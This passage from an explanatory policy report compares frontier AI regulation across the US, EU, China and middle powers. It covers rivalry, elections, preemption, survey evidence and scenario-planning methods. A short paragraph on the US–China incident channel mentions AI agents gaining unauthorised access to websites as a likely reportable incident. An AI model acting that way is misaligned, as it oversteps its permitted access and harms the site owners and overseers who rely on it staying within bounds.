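The link between rivalry and weaker rules is closer in America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*. As CSIS describes it, the plan calls for removing "red tape and onerous regulation" and restricting some federal AI funding for states with burdensome AI rules. It also recommends research into controlling AI systems and federal evaluation of frontier models for national security risks. CSIS points out that several state bills pursue the same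 goals.

These measures, and those that followed, did not all push in one direction.

| US measure | Safety duties on developers | Government access and control |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls, from 2022 | No change | Tighter, then partly relaxed |
| Revocation of Executive Order 14110, January 2025 | Looser | Looser, because officials lost the reports |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Looser, if states give in to funding pressure | Tighter, through federal evaluations |
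| Executive order against state AI laws, December 2025 | Looser, if the government's lawsuits succeed | No change |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | No change | Tighter, but voluntary |
| Directive on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026 | No change | Tighter, for 18 days |

Rivalry can lead a country to loosen some rules and tighten others because the rules burden different people. A safety duty takes up the time and money of a country's own developers, while an export control is meant to hurt the rival more than it hurts them. An official who wants to stay ahead of China has a reason to loosen safety duties and tighten export controls. Officials can also use government access to new models to learn what a rival may soon be able to do.

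The June 2026 directive was an unusual export control because its immediate burden fell on an American company. A government trying to win the AI race may still restrict its own developers if it fears a rival will get hold of their work.

Export controls are a form of regulation, but a poor substitute for safety rules. They determine who may have a chip or a model, but don't require anyone to test whether the model is safe. An American customer could have misused Mythos 5 as easily as a foreign one. Officials can also impose controls by letter and lift them within weeks, with little public explanation, so other developers learn little about what the government expects of them.

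CERRE sees the Action Plan as part of a larger change in which the federal government now treats the whole chain of AI production, from energy and chips to models, as a national asset that it should direct. It argues that this brings American methods closer to China's. The June directive fits this view. But CERRE relies largely on the plan's description of industry, and the voluntary agreements of 2026 left companies freer than the comparison with China suggests.

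Legislators have also rejected the race argument in votes. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and its supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June, and California enacted SB 53 in September.

### China's rules

Chinese leaders also describe AI as a contest between great powers. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in 2018 to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. When officials finalized the measures on generative AI in July 2023, they dropped the draft's general licensing requirement and eased a demand that AI output be accurate. They kept the algorithm filings, the security assessments and the political limits on content.

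Abiri sees a narrower version of the American pattern in these changes, because officials removed obstacles to development but kept their control over speech. He acknowledges that the evidence is circumstantial, since the government deliberates in private. A wish for economic growth would also explain the edits. Whatever the reason, China's officials still adopted the rule after softening it, so belief in a race doesn't have to lead to deregulation.

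### When strict rules spread abroad

Strict rules can also spread from one jurisdiction to others, as California's emission standards did. The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules become global standards without a treaty. Lancieri and colleagues explain that this happens when a large market with capable regulators sets a strict rule, and companies find it cheaper to make one product for the whole world than several versions. For example, the EU required phones sold there to have USB-C charging ports, and Apple then put them in all its new iPhones worldwide. Other governments may later copy the rule.

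Some duties on frontier models are hard to confine to one region. A developer that tests whether a model could help with biological weapons is testing the same model it will sell in Asia and America. If it strengthens its security against theft to satisfy the EU, customers elsewhere benefit too. A duty to label AI-generated content is easier to confine, because a company can switch the labels on only where the law requires them.

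There is some evidence of an effect on frontier AI. For example, OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with the EU's Code of Practice. CERRE notes that the definitions in SB 53 are similar to those in the EU's AI Act, and CSIS finds that state bills overlap with parts of the Act and its Code.

Much of this overlap has other possible sources. The compute thresholds in California and South Korea match the one in Biden's executive order, not the one in the EU's Act. At Seoul in 2024, before the EU's Code existed, companies committed to writing safety frameworks. CSIS says governments and companies shaped each other's ideas. Showing a Brussels effect would require an example of a developer changing its practice outside Europe because of the EU's rules, and neither CSIS nor CERRE documents one.

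Several things have weakened the effect. Apple and Meta both held back new AI models from Europe in 2024, and Meta blamed unpredictable European regulation. Apple released its AI features there the following year, but the episode showed companies can treat Europe separately. Lancieri and colleagues doubt the effect will work for AI at all, because governments see AI as too important to let another jurisdiction set the rules.

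The EU has also made its rules a less settled model for other countries. CERRE says that the EU expected to spread its approach partly through technical standards for high-risk systems, but those standards were late. The Biden administration gave the European approach more weight by coordinating with the EU on AI safety. The Trump administration ended that cooperation, knowing that it was breaking with America's partners.

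### States that depend on others

Most governments regulate models that foreign companies build, often in the United States. CERRE explains that this makes middle powers such as Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore cautious, because they have little power over American developers and stricter duties on their own smaller companies could put them further behind. Much of the profit from AI would also go abroad, even though their citizens would suffer its harms.

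The Trump administration has objected to other countries' digital rules. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry" and said America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. Ten days later Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes and regulations he considered unfair to American companies. In June he broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax within two days.

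The evidence is more mixed for frontier AI rules than for taxes on online services. Bloomberg reported in April 2025 that the US mission to the EU had written to the European Commission to object to the draft Code of Practice. The Commission published the Code anyway, and the EU has not delayed the duties on general-purpose models. In a joint trade statement in August, the EU promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but it did not agree to change the AI Act. American pressure may still affect how firmly the Commission enforces the Act.

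Britain is a more likely case of a government giving way. It joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration, and *The Guardian* reported the same month that ministers had delayed their promised AI bill partly to align with the Trump administration. Abiri instead attributes the delay to ministers' worries about scaring off investment. Both explanations could be true, and ministers would have little reason to publicly admit the first.

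Chips create another kind of dependence. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) reports that South Korea sent more than half of its semiconductor exports to China in 2024 but relies on the United States for security and chipmaking equipment. When the United States tightened its export controls in 2022 and 2023, Samsung and SK Hynix needed American waivers to keep supplying their Chinese factories. In mid-2025, the Trump administration signalled that it might withdraw those waivers.

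This dependence did not prevent a binding rule, since South Korea's AI Basic Act still took effect in January 2026. It may have made the government more cautious about what the Act demands, but domestic lobbying could equally explain the Act's low maximum fine. Tran argues that countries in this position can benefit from it by delaying commitments or, like Singapore, by working with different powers on different subjects. Tran shows that these countries' policies are consistent with such strategies, but explicitly does not claim that governments planned them.

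CERRE sees two options for the EU. The first is to try to build an AI industry and a state strategy on the American or Chinese scale. CERRE considers this unrealistic because the EU is far behind in chips and software, has trouble funding fast-growing companies, and has no central authority comparable to the US or Chinese government. The second is an alliance with the middle powers around moderate regulation, open trade in AI and stronger competition policy. The partners would aim to use AI well throughout their economies rather than try to produce a European OpenAI.

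The second option is more plausible, although Amazon and Microsoft were among the supporters of the project behind the report. An alliance would give its members more bargaining power than any of them has alone. But the US can offer each one a separate trade deal, and a country that leaves the alliance early may get a better one. The members also disagree about whether rules should be binding. This matters to developers, who face guidelines in Japan but fines in the EU, and CERRE may be too quick to treat it as a formality.

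The June directive gave these countries a reason to reduce their dependence. Anthropic's customers abroad lost access to two models because of a decision in Washington that their governments had no part in. That could push a government to build or buy alternatives, or to use Chinese models that anyone can download. It also gives officials an argument for sparing local developers from new regulatory duties.

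### What the US–China dialogue changed

Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue on AI at their meeting in September 2026. Each government published its own version of the terms, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. They are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. The two sides will exchange views on risks and benefits, and set up a channel to tell each other about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the next meeting would take place by November.

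The published terms impose no duties on developers and don't limit what either country may build. Earlier international efforts were similar. Abiri notes that the only firm commitment in the Bletchley Declaration, which the United States, China and others signed at Britain's 2023 AI summit, was to meet again. Chris McGuire, a former White House security official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the September result may be close to the most the two countries' relationship allows. He says China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

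Before the November talks in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out somewhat larger aims. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, he wanted the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and warn each other of serious incidents. If both governments already fear accidents at home, as in the second version of the game, shared testing methods could help persuade each that the other is being careful. An incident channel helps less, because a warning after an accident gives little information about the precautions taken before it.

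The channel could still affect domestic rules. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. He expects one trigger to be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Unless Congress requires companies to report such incidents, American officials who want to warn Beijing of one like the Hugging Face attack will often have to rely on a company choosing to tell them first.

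## How do public opinion and political institutions change the outcome?

Whether Congress makes companies report incidents depends partly on what voters want and partly on how Congress makes law. Surveys suggest that most people want AI regulated, whether their country has strict rules or hardly any. How much this support affects the law depends on who can propose a rule and who can block it.

### What people in seven countries want

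*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a survey of 14,239 adults in seven countries. The polling company Dynata ran it online in December 2025, with quotas for age, gender and education. In one question, respondents rated how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as neutral.

Respondents then saw nine pairs of invented proposals and chose one from each pair. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation, came from either government authorities or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers combined these features at random to estimate how much each one affected people's choices, a method called a conjoint experiment.

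| Country | Sample | Mean support for regulation (1–7) | Preferred aim | Preferred author | Preferred level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2,036 | 5.59 | Leans to safety | Government | National |
| Britain | 2,029 | 5.54 | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | 2,012 | 5.40 | Safety | Government | No clear preference |
| Germany | 2,010 | 5.30 | Safety | Government | International |
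| Brazil | 2,066 | 5.28 | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 2,026 | 5.07 | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | 2,060 | 4.77 | Leans to safety | No clear preference | International |

Average support was above the midpoint in every country. Across the whole sample, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. The proposal's author and level had about a quarter as much effect. In China and India, the preference for safety fell just short of statistical significance.

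The survey covered AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, so it doesn't show what people think of duties for companies that train frontier models. It also left out any drawbacks of regulation. About 39 per cent of respondents failed a demanding attention check, but excluding them barely changed the results. Chinese respondents rated every proposal higher than people elsewhere did, which the researchers attributed to differences in how people use rating scales. China's first place in the table may therefore be weak evidence of stronger support for the proposals.

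Preferences this similar can't by themselves explain why the laws differ. Average support was almost the same in the United States and Germany, yet developers face binding EU duties in Germany and no federal statute in the United States. Support was higher in Britain than in either country, but Britain has no frontier AI law. Public support could still have helped to produce the AI Act or California's SB 53, and might even have been necessary for them.

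The countries also differ somewhat in how strongly people prefer safety. Opinion can influence laws, but laws can also influence opinion. Germans answered the survey more than a year after the EU adopted its AI Act, so their answers can't show what they wanted beforehand.

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared ordinary respondents with an elite group of highly educated, high-income people in managerial or professional jobs. The elite group also preferred safety to innovation, but less strongly. Legislators and their advisers mostly come from this group, which might help explain why policy is looser than the public wants. However, the researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance, and they didn't survey legislators.

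### Preferring regulation and voting on it

People can agree that AI needs regulation without basing their vote on it. Suppose that 210,000 of a district's 300,000 voters want AI regulated, but only 1 per cent of them would change their vote over it. A legislator who opposes regulation then risks losing 2,100 votes. If 5,000 other voters oppose regulation and half of them would change their vote over it, supporting it risks losing 2,500, so the legislator has reason to side with the much smaller group.

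American polls from the 2026 midterm elections differ widely on how much AI mattered to voters. In an October poll by the New York Times and Siena, less than 1 per cent of voters called AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026). Gallup found that the subject ranked tenth of eleven issues. But in exit polls, 55 per cent of voters in Ohio, 57 per cent in Texas and 53 per cent in Mississippi said it was a crucial or major factor.

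These results are compatible because a voter can name only one most important issue but can call many issues major factors. Answers to the first question better indicate whether AI alone would change someone's vote, while answers to the second show that candidates had a reason to talk about AI. Neither question separates views on frontier models from views on data centres, which many people oppose because of electricity prices, noise or land use.

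Voters also have to choose a candidate's whole programme. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed building a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. An NBC exit poll found that 65 per cent of Democrats and 39 per cent of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. Worry about AI may have moved some people towards the Democrats, or people who already supported the Democrats may have taken up an issue their candidates were raising.

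### What the midterms changed

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. The Associated Press count the next afternoon gave them 237 of the 435 House seats and, with allied independents, 54 of the 100 Senate seats (Murray and Miranda, *After landslide win, Democrats now pressed to deliver on promises*). The new Congress meets in January 2027, so the election had not changed any federal AI law by December.

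Voters did decide some local questions directly. They approved bans or restrictions on data centres in at least 38 jurisdictions, according to a column by the technology journalist Casey Newton, summarised in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). The Cato Institute, which generally favours light regulation, points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that some only changed approval or zoning rules. A town that can block a data centre still can't make a developer test its models, and, as Newton notes, AI companies can build somewhere else.

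The new majority will find it easier to investigate companies than to legislate. Committee chairs can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's consent. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* (2026). That deadline is shorter than California's or New York's, but compliance is voluntary.

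Passing a law is much harder. A minority in the Senate can block most bills with a filibuster unless 60 senators vote to end debate. President Trump can then veto a bill, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. By the count after the election, the Democrats were six votes short of ending a Senate debate on their own. To override a veto, they would need 13 more votes in the Senate and 53 more in the House if every member voted.

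The National Law Review expects bipartisan bills such as the FRONTIER Act to have an advantage. The journalist Shakeel Hashim is more optimistic. According to Newsroom America, he predicts that a frontier bill will pass in early 2027 and that Trump might sign it. The election gave Democrats more control over what such a bill says, but it may have made a deal with Trump harder, because he wants federal law to override state AI laws and Democrats now have less reason to agree.

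### Federal preemption and the states

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. By late 2026, several attempts to use it to give developers one national rule had failed or remained unfinished.

In the autumn after the Senate rejected the ten-year ban on state AI regulation, Republican leaders considered adding preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, but dropped the idea in December 2025 after members of both parties opposed it. Trump then signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary to identify state laws the administration considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also called for a legislative proposal to preempt state laws, with exceptions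 for subjects such as child safety.

The order didn't repeal any state law, because a president can direct federal agencies but can't cancel a state statute. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. One argument suggested in the order is that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce between states. The Supreme Court made a similar argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California law on pork even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

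The FRONTIER Act as first introduced would have replaced state duties with federal ones. The National Law Review expects Congress to be far less likely to preempt state laws after the midterms, because Democratic proposals generally treat federal rules as a minimum. State laws would then remain the standard that companies have to meet.

Major federal laws are hard to pass, so the obstacles that have held up binding federal rules have also kept Congress from overriding state rules. If Congress could pass laws by simple majority and the president had no veto, the United States might have a frontier AI statute by now, or it might equally have had a ban on state regulation since 2025.

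State legislatures face fewer obstacles than Congress. California, New York and Illinois had Democratic governors and Democratic majorities in both chambers when they adopted their frontier laws, and none of the three states requires 60 per cent of a chamber to end debate on an ordinary bill. One-party control does not guarantee a law. California's Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047, but a veto in one state leaves the other 49 able to act. In *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, Bracy (2026) expects the Democrats' gains in governors' races to bring more state activity.

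### How state legislators voted before ChatGPT

Earlier votes suggest that AI divided the parties only when a bill was about protecting people. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) examined state AI bills from 2018 to August 2022. A national database listed 181 bills, and states had enacted 27 of them.

The researchers first asked which states adopted AI laws, and when. They then analysed 3,003 votes by individual legislators and divided the bills into two groups. One group contained bills on consumer protection, such as limits on facial recognition or on discrimination by insurers. The other mostly contained bills on economic development, such as a Utah partnership between universities and companies.

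After accounting for ideology and conditions in each state, the researchers estimated that a Democrat had a 99.8 per cent chance of voting yes on the consumer-protection bills, compared with 84 per cent for a Republican. On the other bills, party made no clear difference. The gap between the parties on AI votes grew over time, and by the last year it was larger than on the average bill.

Even on consumer protection, most Republicans voted yes. But the study covers only final votes, and legislative leaders rarely hold a final vote on a bill they expect to fail. Bills that divided the parties more sharply may never have reached one.

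States with higher unemployment were less likely to adopt AI laws. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators didn't want to seem indifferent to people's jobs, although they had no direct evidence of motives. They also link high inflation to fewer laws, but the evidence for this is weaker. They used one national inflation rate for each year, which makes it hard to separate inflation from anything else that happened nationwide that year. States under full Democratic control were somewhat more likely to adopt AI laws, but this result was not statistically significant at the usual level.

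The data end three months before the release of ChatGPT. State legislators have introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the last two sessions, according to the Cato Institute, and some now cover frontier developers, which the older bills didn't. All three states with frontier laws had full Democratic control, which fits the earlier result. However, three states is a small sample, and several of the developers are in California.

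Republicans have also become harder to classify as for or against AI regulation. A Republican sponsored the Utah frontier bill that Trump's White House helped defeat. Republicans and Democrats have jointly sponsored the main federal bills, and MeriTalk notes that Republican senator Josh Hawley wants AI developers to face new legal liability. Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between left-right ideology and public support for AI regulation across the seven countries they studied. If this is also true within the United States, the partisan gap that Parinandi and colleagues found may have come more from politicians than from their voters.

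### The EU's power over its single market

The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow. For the AI Act it relied mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets it replace differing national rules with common ones so that goods and services can move freely between members. Supporters of federal preemption in the United States make a similar argument. But the EU set binding common duties in place of the rules its members might have written, whereas the American proposals of 2025 would have blocked state rules without first creating federal duties.

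The Commission proposes EU laws, and both the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, have to approve them. Most laws, including the AI Act, need the votes there of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. A group of at least four governments can block a law if they represent more than 35 per cent of the population.

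These voting rules mattered when France, Germany and Italy proposed self-regulation for foundation models in November 2023. The three countries have nearly half of the EU's population, so they needed only one more government to block the Act. That gave them bargaining power, but blocking the Act would also have meant losing the parts they supported. They won some concessions, and all 27 governments endorsed the final text in February 2024.

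German developers now face binding EU duties that their government at first resisted, which makes Germany a good example of an institution changing the outcome. If each EU country had made its own rules, the three largest would probably have started with something weaker. We can't be sure, because governments sometimes take a tougher position in negotiations than they would adopt at home.

The EU AI Act applies directly in every member state, so France can't exempt Mistral by passing a national law. The Commission also enforces the duties on general-purpose models itself, which limits how leniently a government can treat its own companies. Repealing the Act would require a new proposal from the Commission and the approval of both Parliament and the Council, whereas Trump could revoke Biden's executive order on his own.

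### Rule-making in China

China's agencies can write binding rules much faster than the EU can pass laws. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on generative AI in April 2023 and the final version in July, while the EU took about three years to pass the AI Act. The Cyberspace Administration is both a government agency and the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping leads. No opposition party or independent court can block its rules.

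Agencies still have to bargain with one another. Six other bodies, including the ministries for industry and for science, joined the Cyberspace Administration in issuing the final measures. They may have helped soften the draft, since their work includes promoting new technology.

A general AI law has made much less progress. China's cabinet, the State Council, listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the 2025 plan, while legal scholars published their own drafts. In October 2025 the national legislature instead amended the Cybersecurity Law to add a short provision that supports AI research and calls for better ethical rules and risk monitoring. Through late 2026, China still relied mainly on separate measures for particular services and kinds of content.

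Officials haven't fully explained the change. They may have wanted to avoid burdening Chinese companies, or to keep rules they can revise within months. The choice limits regulators, because Chinese ministries can create only minor penalties on their own authority, so the measures on generative AI refer to other laws for punishment.

Chinese respondents supported AI regulation most, on average, in the seven-country survey, but they can't vote the government out. Their views may still matter if officials worry about unrest, or if people complain about fraud or offensive content. Such pressure could give the government reason to regulate what chatbots produce, but it gives less reason to regulate dangers the public hasn't yet seen.

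### Do national stories explain the rules?

Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues (2026), in *How national narratives drive AI policy*, argue that the differences between American, Chinese and EU policies come from national narratives, not just from economic interests or technical disagreements. These narratives are shared stories, rooted in history, about who a people are and what role their government should have in technology.

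Such stories could affect policy by making some proposals seem natural and others alien. An American politician may find it easier to defend a rule as a way to win a race than as a precaution. But national stories change slowly, so, like fixed labels such as "market-driven", they do not easily explain why the United States issued Biden's order and then revoked it.

Countries also have more than one story about AI. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) describes two in the American debate. In one, AI is dangerous enough that countries should slow down and act together. In the other, the United States has to beat China. These stories support opposite policies, so anyone who uses narratives to explain regulation also has to explain why one of them won. Elections and lobbying are obvious possible reasons. Antoine and Chalmers similarly warn against treating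 a national AI strategy as a fixed expression of national identity, because governments write each strategy for a particular purpose.

### Three meanings of "safety"

Guo and Zhang (2026) argue in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* that the EU, the United States and China use the term "AI safety" for different things. They collected official texts from 2023 to 2025, including the AI Act, Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They then recorded which words appeared within 15 words of each other more often than chance would predict.

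Their measure, normalised pointwise mutual information, compares how often two words *x* and *y* appear together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

NPMI(*x*, *y*) = log₂[P(*x*, *y*) / (P(*x*)P(*y*))] ÷ −log₂ P(*x*, *y*)

P is the share of 15-word windows that contain a given word or pair of words. The score is 0 for unrelated words and 1 for words that only ever appear together. For example, if two words each appear in 10 per cent of windows and appear together in 5 per cent, the score is log₂ 5 ÷ log₂ 20, or about 0.54.

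| Jurisdiction | Uses of "safety" | Most closely associated words | What the researchers say it governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 154 | Health (0.52), security (0.32) | A product to certify |
| United States | 26 | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | A system to optimise |
| China | 196 (*anquan*) | Stability (0.24), evaluation (0.23) | Infrastructure to keep stable |

Guo and Zhang conclude that governments share a vocabulary despite deeper differences, and that they can't coordinate their rules through technical adjustments alone. The contrast between the EU and China is believable because the AI Act borrows from product-safety law, which protects health, while Chinese officials connect AI with social order.

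The American result is much weaker. Twenty-six uses of "safety" is surprisingly few for a collection that includes Biden's long order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. "Robustness" and "reliability" each appear in only 15 of the American windows, which is exactly the number a single use of a word produces if the window moves forward one word at a time. The claim that Americans treat safety as an engineering property may therefore depend on a single passage.

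Translation and the choice of documents could also explain some of the difference. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which the English analysis counts separately. The EU collection includes a long statute with detailed procedures, and the American one has no comparable statute, so some of the contrast may be between laws and statements of principle. The claim that coordination is nearly impossible goes too far, because American state laws and the EU's Code of Practice include several of the same duties for frontier developers.

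### Does official language cause policy or justify it?

Neither study of ideas can settle this, because both draw much of their evidence from the policies they are meant to explain. The "rights-driven" label for the EU has the same problem.

The Trump administration's AI policy changed while its language stayed the same. Throughout 2025 and 2026 it talked about innovation and American leadership, but it also attacked state AI laws, set up voluntary testing and briefly restricted two Anthropic models. After the midterms, Trump still declared himself "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", according to MeriTalk. A reader would not have predicted the restrictions from this language alone.

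Institutions can also determine the language of AI rules. Article 114 allows the EU to act for the sake of its internal market, so officials have to present AI rules as market rules even if their main worry is fundamental rights or loss of control. The Cyberspace Administration of China is responsible for online content, which may be why so many Chinese AI rules are about content. In both cases, wording that seems to reflect a national way of thinking could come from the legal powers of the body that wrote it.

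Language has a clearer effect once it becomes law. The European Commission can demand information from a developer because the AI Act defines "systemic risk" and attaches duties to it. Officials would have to change the Act to drop those duties, and companies can dispute its meaning in court. A phrase in a strategy or speech has no legal force, and the next government can stop using it.

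## How do scenario methods identify drivers?

Laws, votes and official documents are evidence of past government decisions. To find out what could push them to regulate later, officials often ask experts. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) found that expert panels were the most common foresight method in the national AI strategies it analysed. Scenario development appeared in 55 per cent of the strategies, and cross-impact analysis, which scores how factors affect one another, in 20 per cent.

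### From a list of factors to a few stories

Scenario planning means describing a small set of different but believable futures and preparing for each, without trying to predict which will happen. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) traces the method's prominence to the oil company Shell. In the early 1970s, Shell's planners wrote scenarios that ranged from oil-producing countries restricting supply to uninterrupted growth. When the 1973 oil embargo began, Shell's leaders had already worked through a similar disruption.

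A typical exercise has five steps:

1. List the factors that could affect the subject, such as new capabilities, chip supply or public trust.
2. Rate each factor for influence and for uncertainty. A factor that rates high on both is a critical uncertainty.
3. Define the states that each critical uncertainty could be in, such as slow or fast progress.
4. Combine the states and remove combinations that are contradictory or implausible.
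5. Write a narrative for each combination worth keeping.

Abdelwahed and colleagues list the usual tests of a good scenario. It should be plausible, internally consistent and relevant to the decision, and it should challenge what people expect. The scenarios in a set should also differ in structure, so that they aren't all variations on one story.

The second step can discard a strong driver because it is unlikely to change. If experts rate factors from 1 to 5, the 60-vote rule in the US Senate might get 5 for influence on federal AI law but 1 for uncertainty. The rule would then be the same in every scenario, even though it strongly affects what Congress can pass. So although critical uncertainties help identify what could make the future different, they are a poor guide to why countries have different rules now.

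### Britain's AI scenarios for 2030

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which officials wrote in 2023 to inform that year's AI Safety Summit, started from five critical uncertainties. These were how capable AI becomes, who owns it and has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how far countries cooperate. The second edition, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), explains how the office turned these uncertainties into stories.

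Officials gave each of the five uncertainties two extreme but plausible outcomes, which made 2^5 = 32 combinations. They then used morphological analysis, which compares each outcome with every other to find pairs that don't fit together. Ruling out one pair removes eight of the 32 combinations. This left 13, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. Over 70 experts contributed to the exercise.

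None of the five scenarios scores above 3 out of 5 for global cooperation, partly because GO-Science deliberately left out largely favourable futures to give policymakers difficult problems to work on. A reader who took the set as a forecast might wrongly conclude that experts had ruled out strong cooperation. The 2026 edition added a more hopeful scenario, Augmented Growth, in which allies agree on safety standards.

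For the new edition, published in June 2026, officials kept most of the original framework but made adoption and labour displacement separate uncertainties. The six critical uncertainties are now capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement, and global cooperation, each with a scale from 1 to 5. The five scenarios range from Slow Burn, in which progress slows and AI disrupts less than people expected, to Take-Off, in which AI outperforms experts at almost every cognitive task and an arms race pushes safety aside. GO-Science doesn't estimate how likely any of them is.

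Both editions leave out any policy intervention by the UK government so that departments can test their own proposals against each future, though the first edition says it is implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. Without those interventions, the scenarios describe conditions in which Britain might regulate but don't predict whether it will. An official can use Take-Off to consider how a frontier AI bill would work, but not to find out whether those conditions would lead Parliament to pass one.

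This restriction makes sense for testing policies, but it removes the link that matters most for explaining them. The 2026 edition says that public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, particularly if it led to major government intervention. It then excludes such intervention from its scope. The scenarios do include other governments' actions, such as trade controls or shared standards, but as background to British decisions.

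### Scenarios that include a binding agreement

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used a similar method for its 2025 scenarios, *Advanced AI Possible Futures*. Its researchers listed 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI, then kept nine that they considered reasonably independent of one another. They defined each as something that either happens or doesn't. For example, US–China rivalry counts as escalating if both governments have launched very large AI projects, such as investments of over $10 billion, to outpace each other.

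Nine yes-or-no factors give 2^9 = 512 combinations. The researchers examined factors in pairs and triplets, removed combinations they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten narratives. Ruling out one pair of answers removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total, so the final narratives depend heavily on these judgements.

Some of the judgements are questionable. The researchers ruled out an AI arms race unless AI could speed up AI research at least threefold, because they thought governments would not otherwise make AI a national security priority. But the United States was already restricting exports of advanced chips to China in 2022. The researchers also left out scenarios with powerful open models but no large-scale misuse. They considered this combination plausible, but thought misuse was more relevant to policy and wanted a manageable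 number of scenarios. If a future is missing from the final set, that is therefore weak evidence that the researchers thought it unlikely.

One of the nine factors is itself a rule, namely a binding agreement among at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, to restrict the development of models above some threshold. The nine do not include laws passed by a single jurisdiction, such as California's SB 53.

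The factors the researchers set aside are more useful for finding drivers of regulation than those they kept. They classed ten as "upstream", meaning they act mainly by changing other factors. One is a public backlash in which more than 70 per cent of American, European and Chinese citizens want to stop AI progress completely. The researchers expected this to make a multilateral agreement more likely. Another is at least half of Americans coming to see AI systems as conscious. The researchers expected this to affect the chance and details of such an agreement, but didn't say in which direction. These are hypotheses about what could influence a rule, although the researchers support each with only a sentence or so of reasoning.

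| | GO-Science, 2023 | GO-Science, 2026 | Centre for Future Generations, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main factors | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Possible states | Two ends of an axis | Scale from 1 to 5 | Yes or no |
| Scenarios | 5 | 5 | About 10 initial narratives |
| Job losses | Part of the use of AI | A critical uncertainty | "Downstream", so not a main factor |
| New rules | UK policy left out | UK policy left out | Multilateral agreement is a main factor |

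The treatment of job losses shows how much the choice of factors depends on the team. GO-Science made job losses a critical uncertainty because AI's effect on jobs is a separate question from how widely people use it. The Centre for Future Generations treated them mostly as a result of how autonomous AI becomes. Either choice is defensible, but only the first prompts officials to ask how mass unemployment would affect AI policy. The effect isn't obvious, since Parinandi and colleagues found that American states with higher unemployment were less likely to adopt AI laws.

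### A survey of what experts want and expect

In a Delphi survey, experts give their judgements in several anonymous rounds. In the conventional version, they see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own, and the organisers hope for a consensus. A Policy Delphi is designed to bring out disagreements and the reasons behind them, because policy questions rarely have one correct answer.

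For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) ran a two-round Policy Delphi on European AI governance in mid-2024. They invited 203 people and 29 took part, 22 in the first round and 19 in the second, including 12 who did both. Most were academics, EU policymakers or staff of think tanks and other non-governmental organisations. Only two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry.

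In the first round, experts rated how probable and how desirable various developments were, on scales from 1 to 5, and ranked risks and priorities. The second round covered particular policies. The researchers didn't give the panel the detailed first-round results to reconsider, and they let new people join for the second round. The exercise therefore resembled two linked surveys more than a conventional Delphi.

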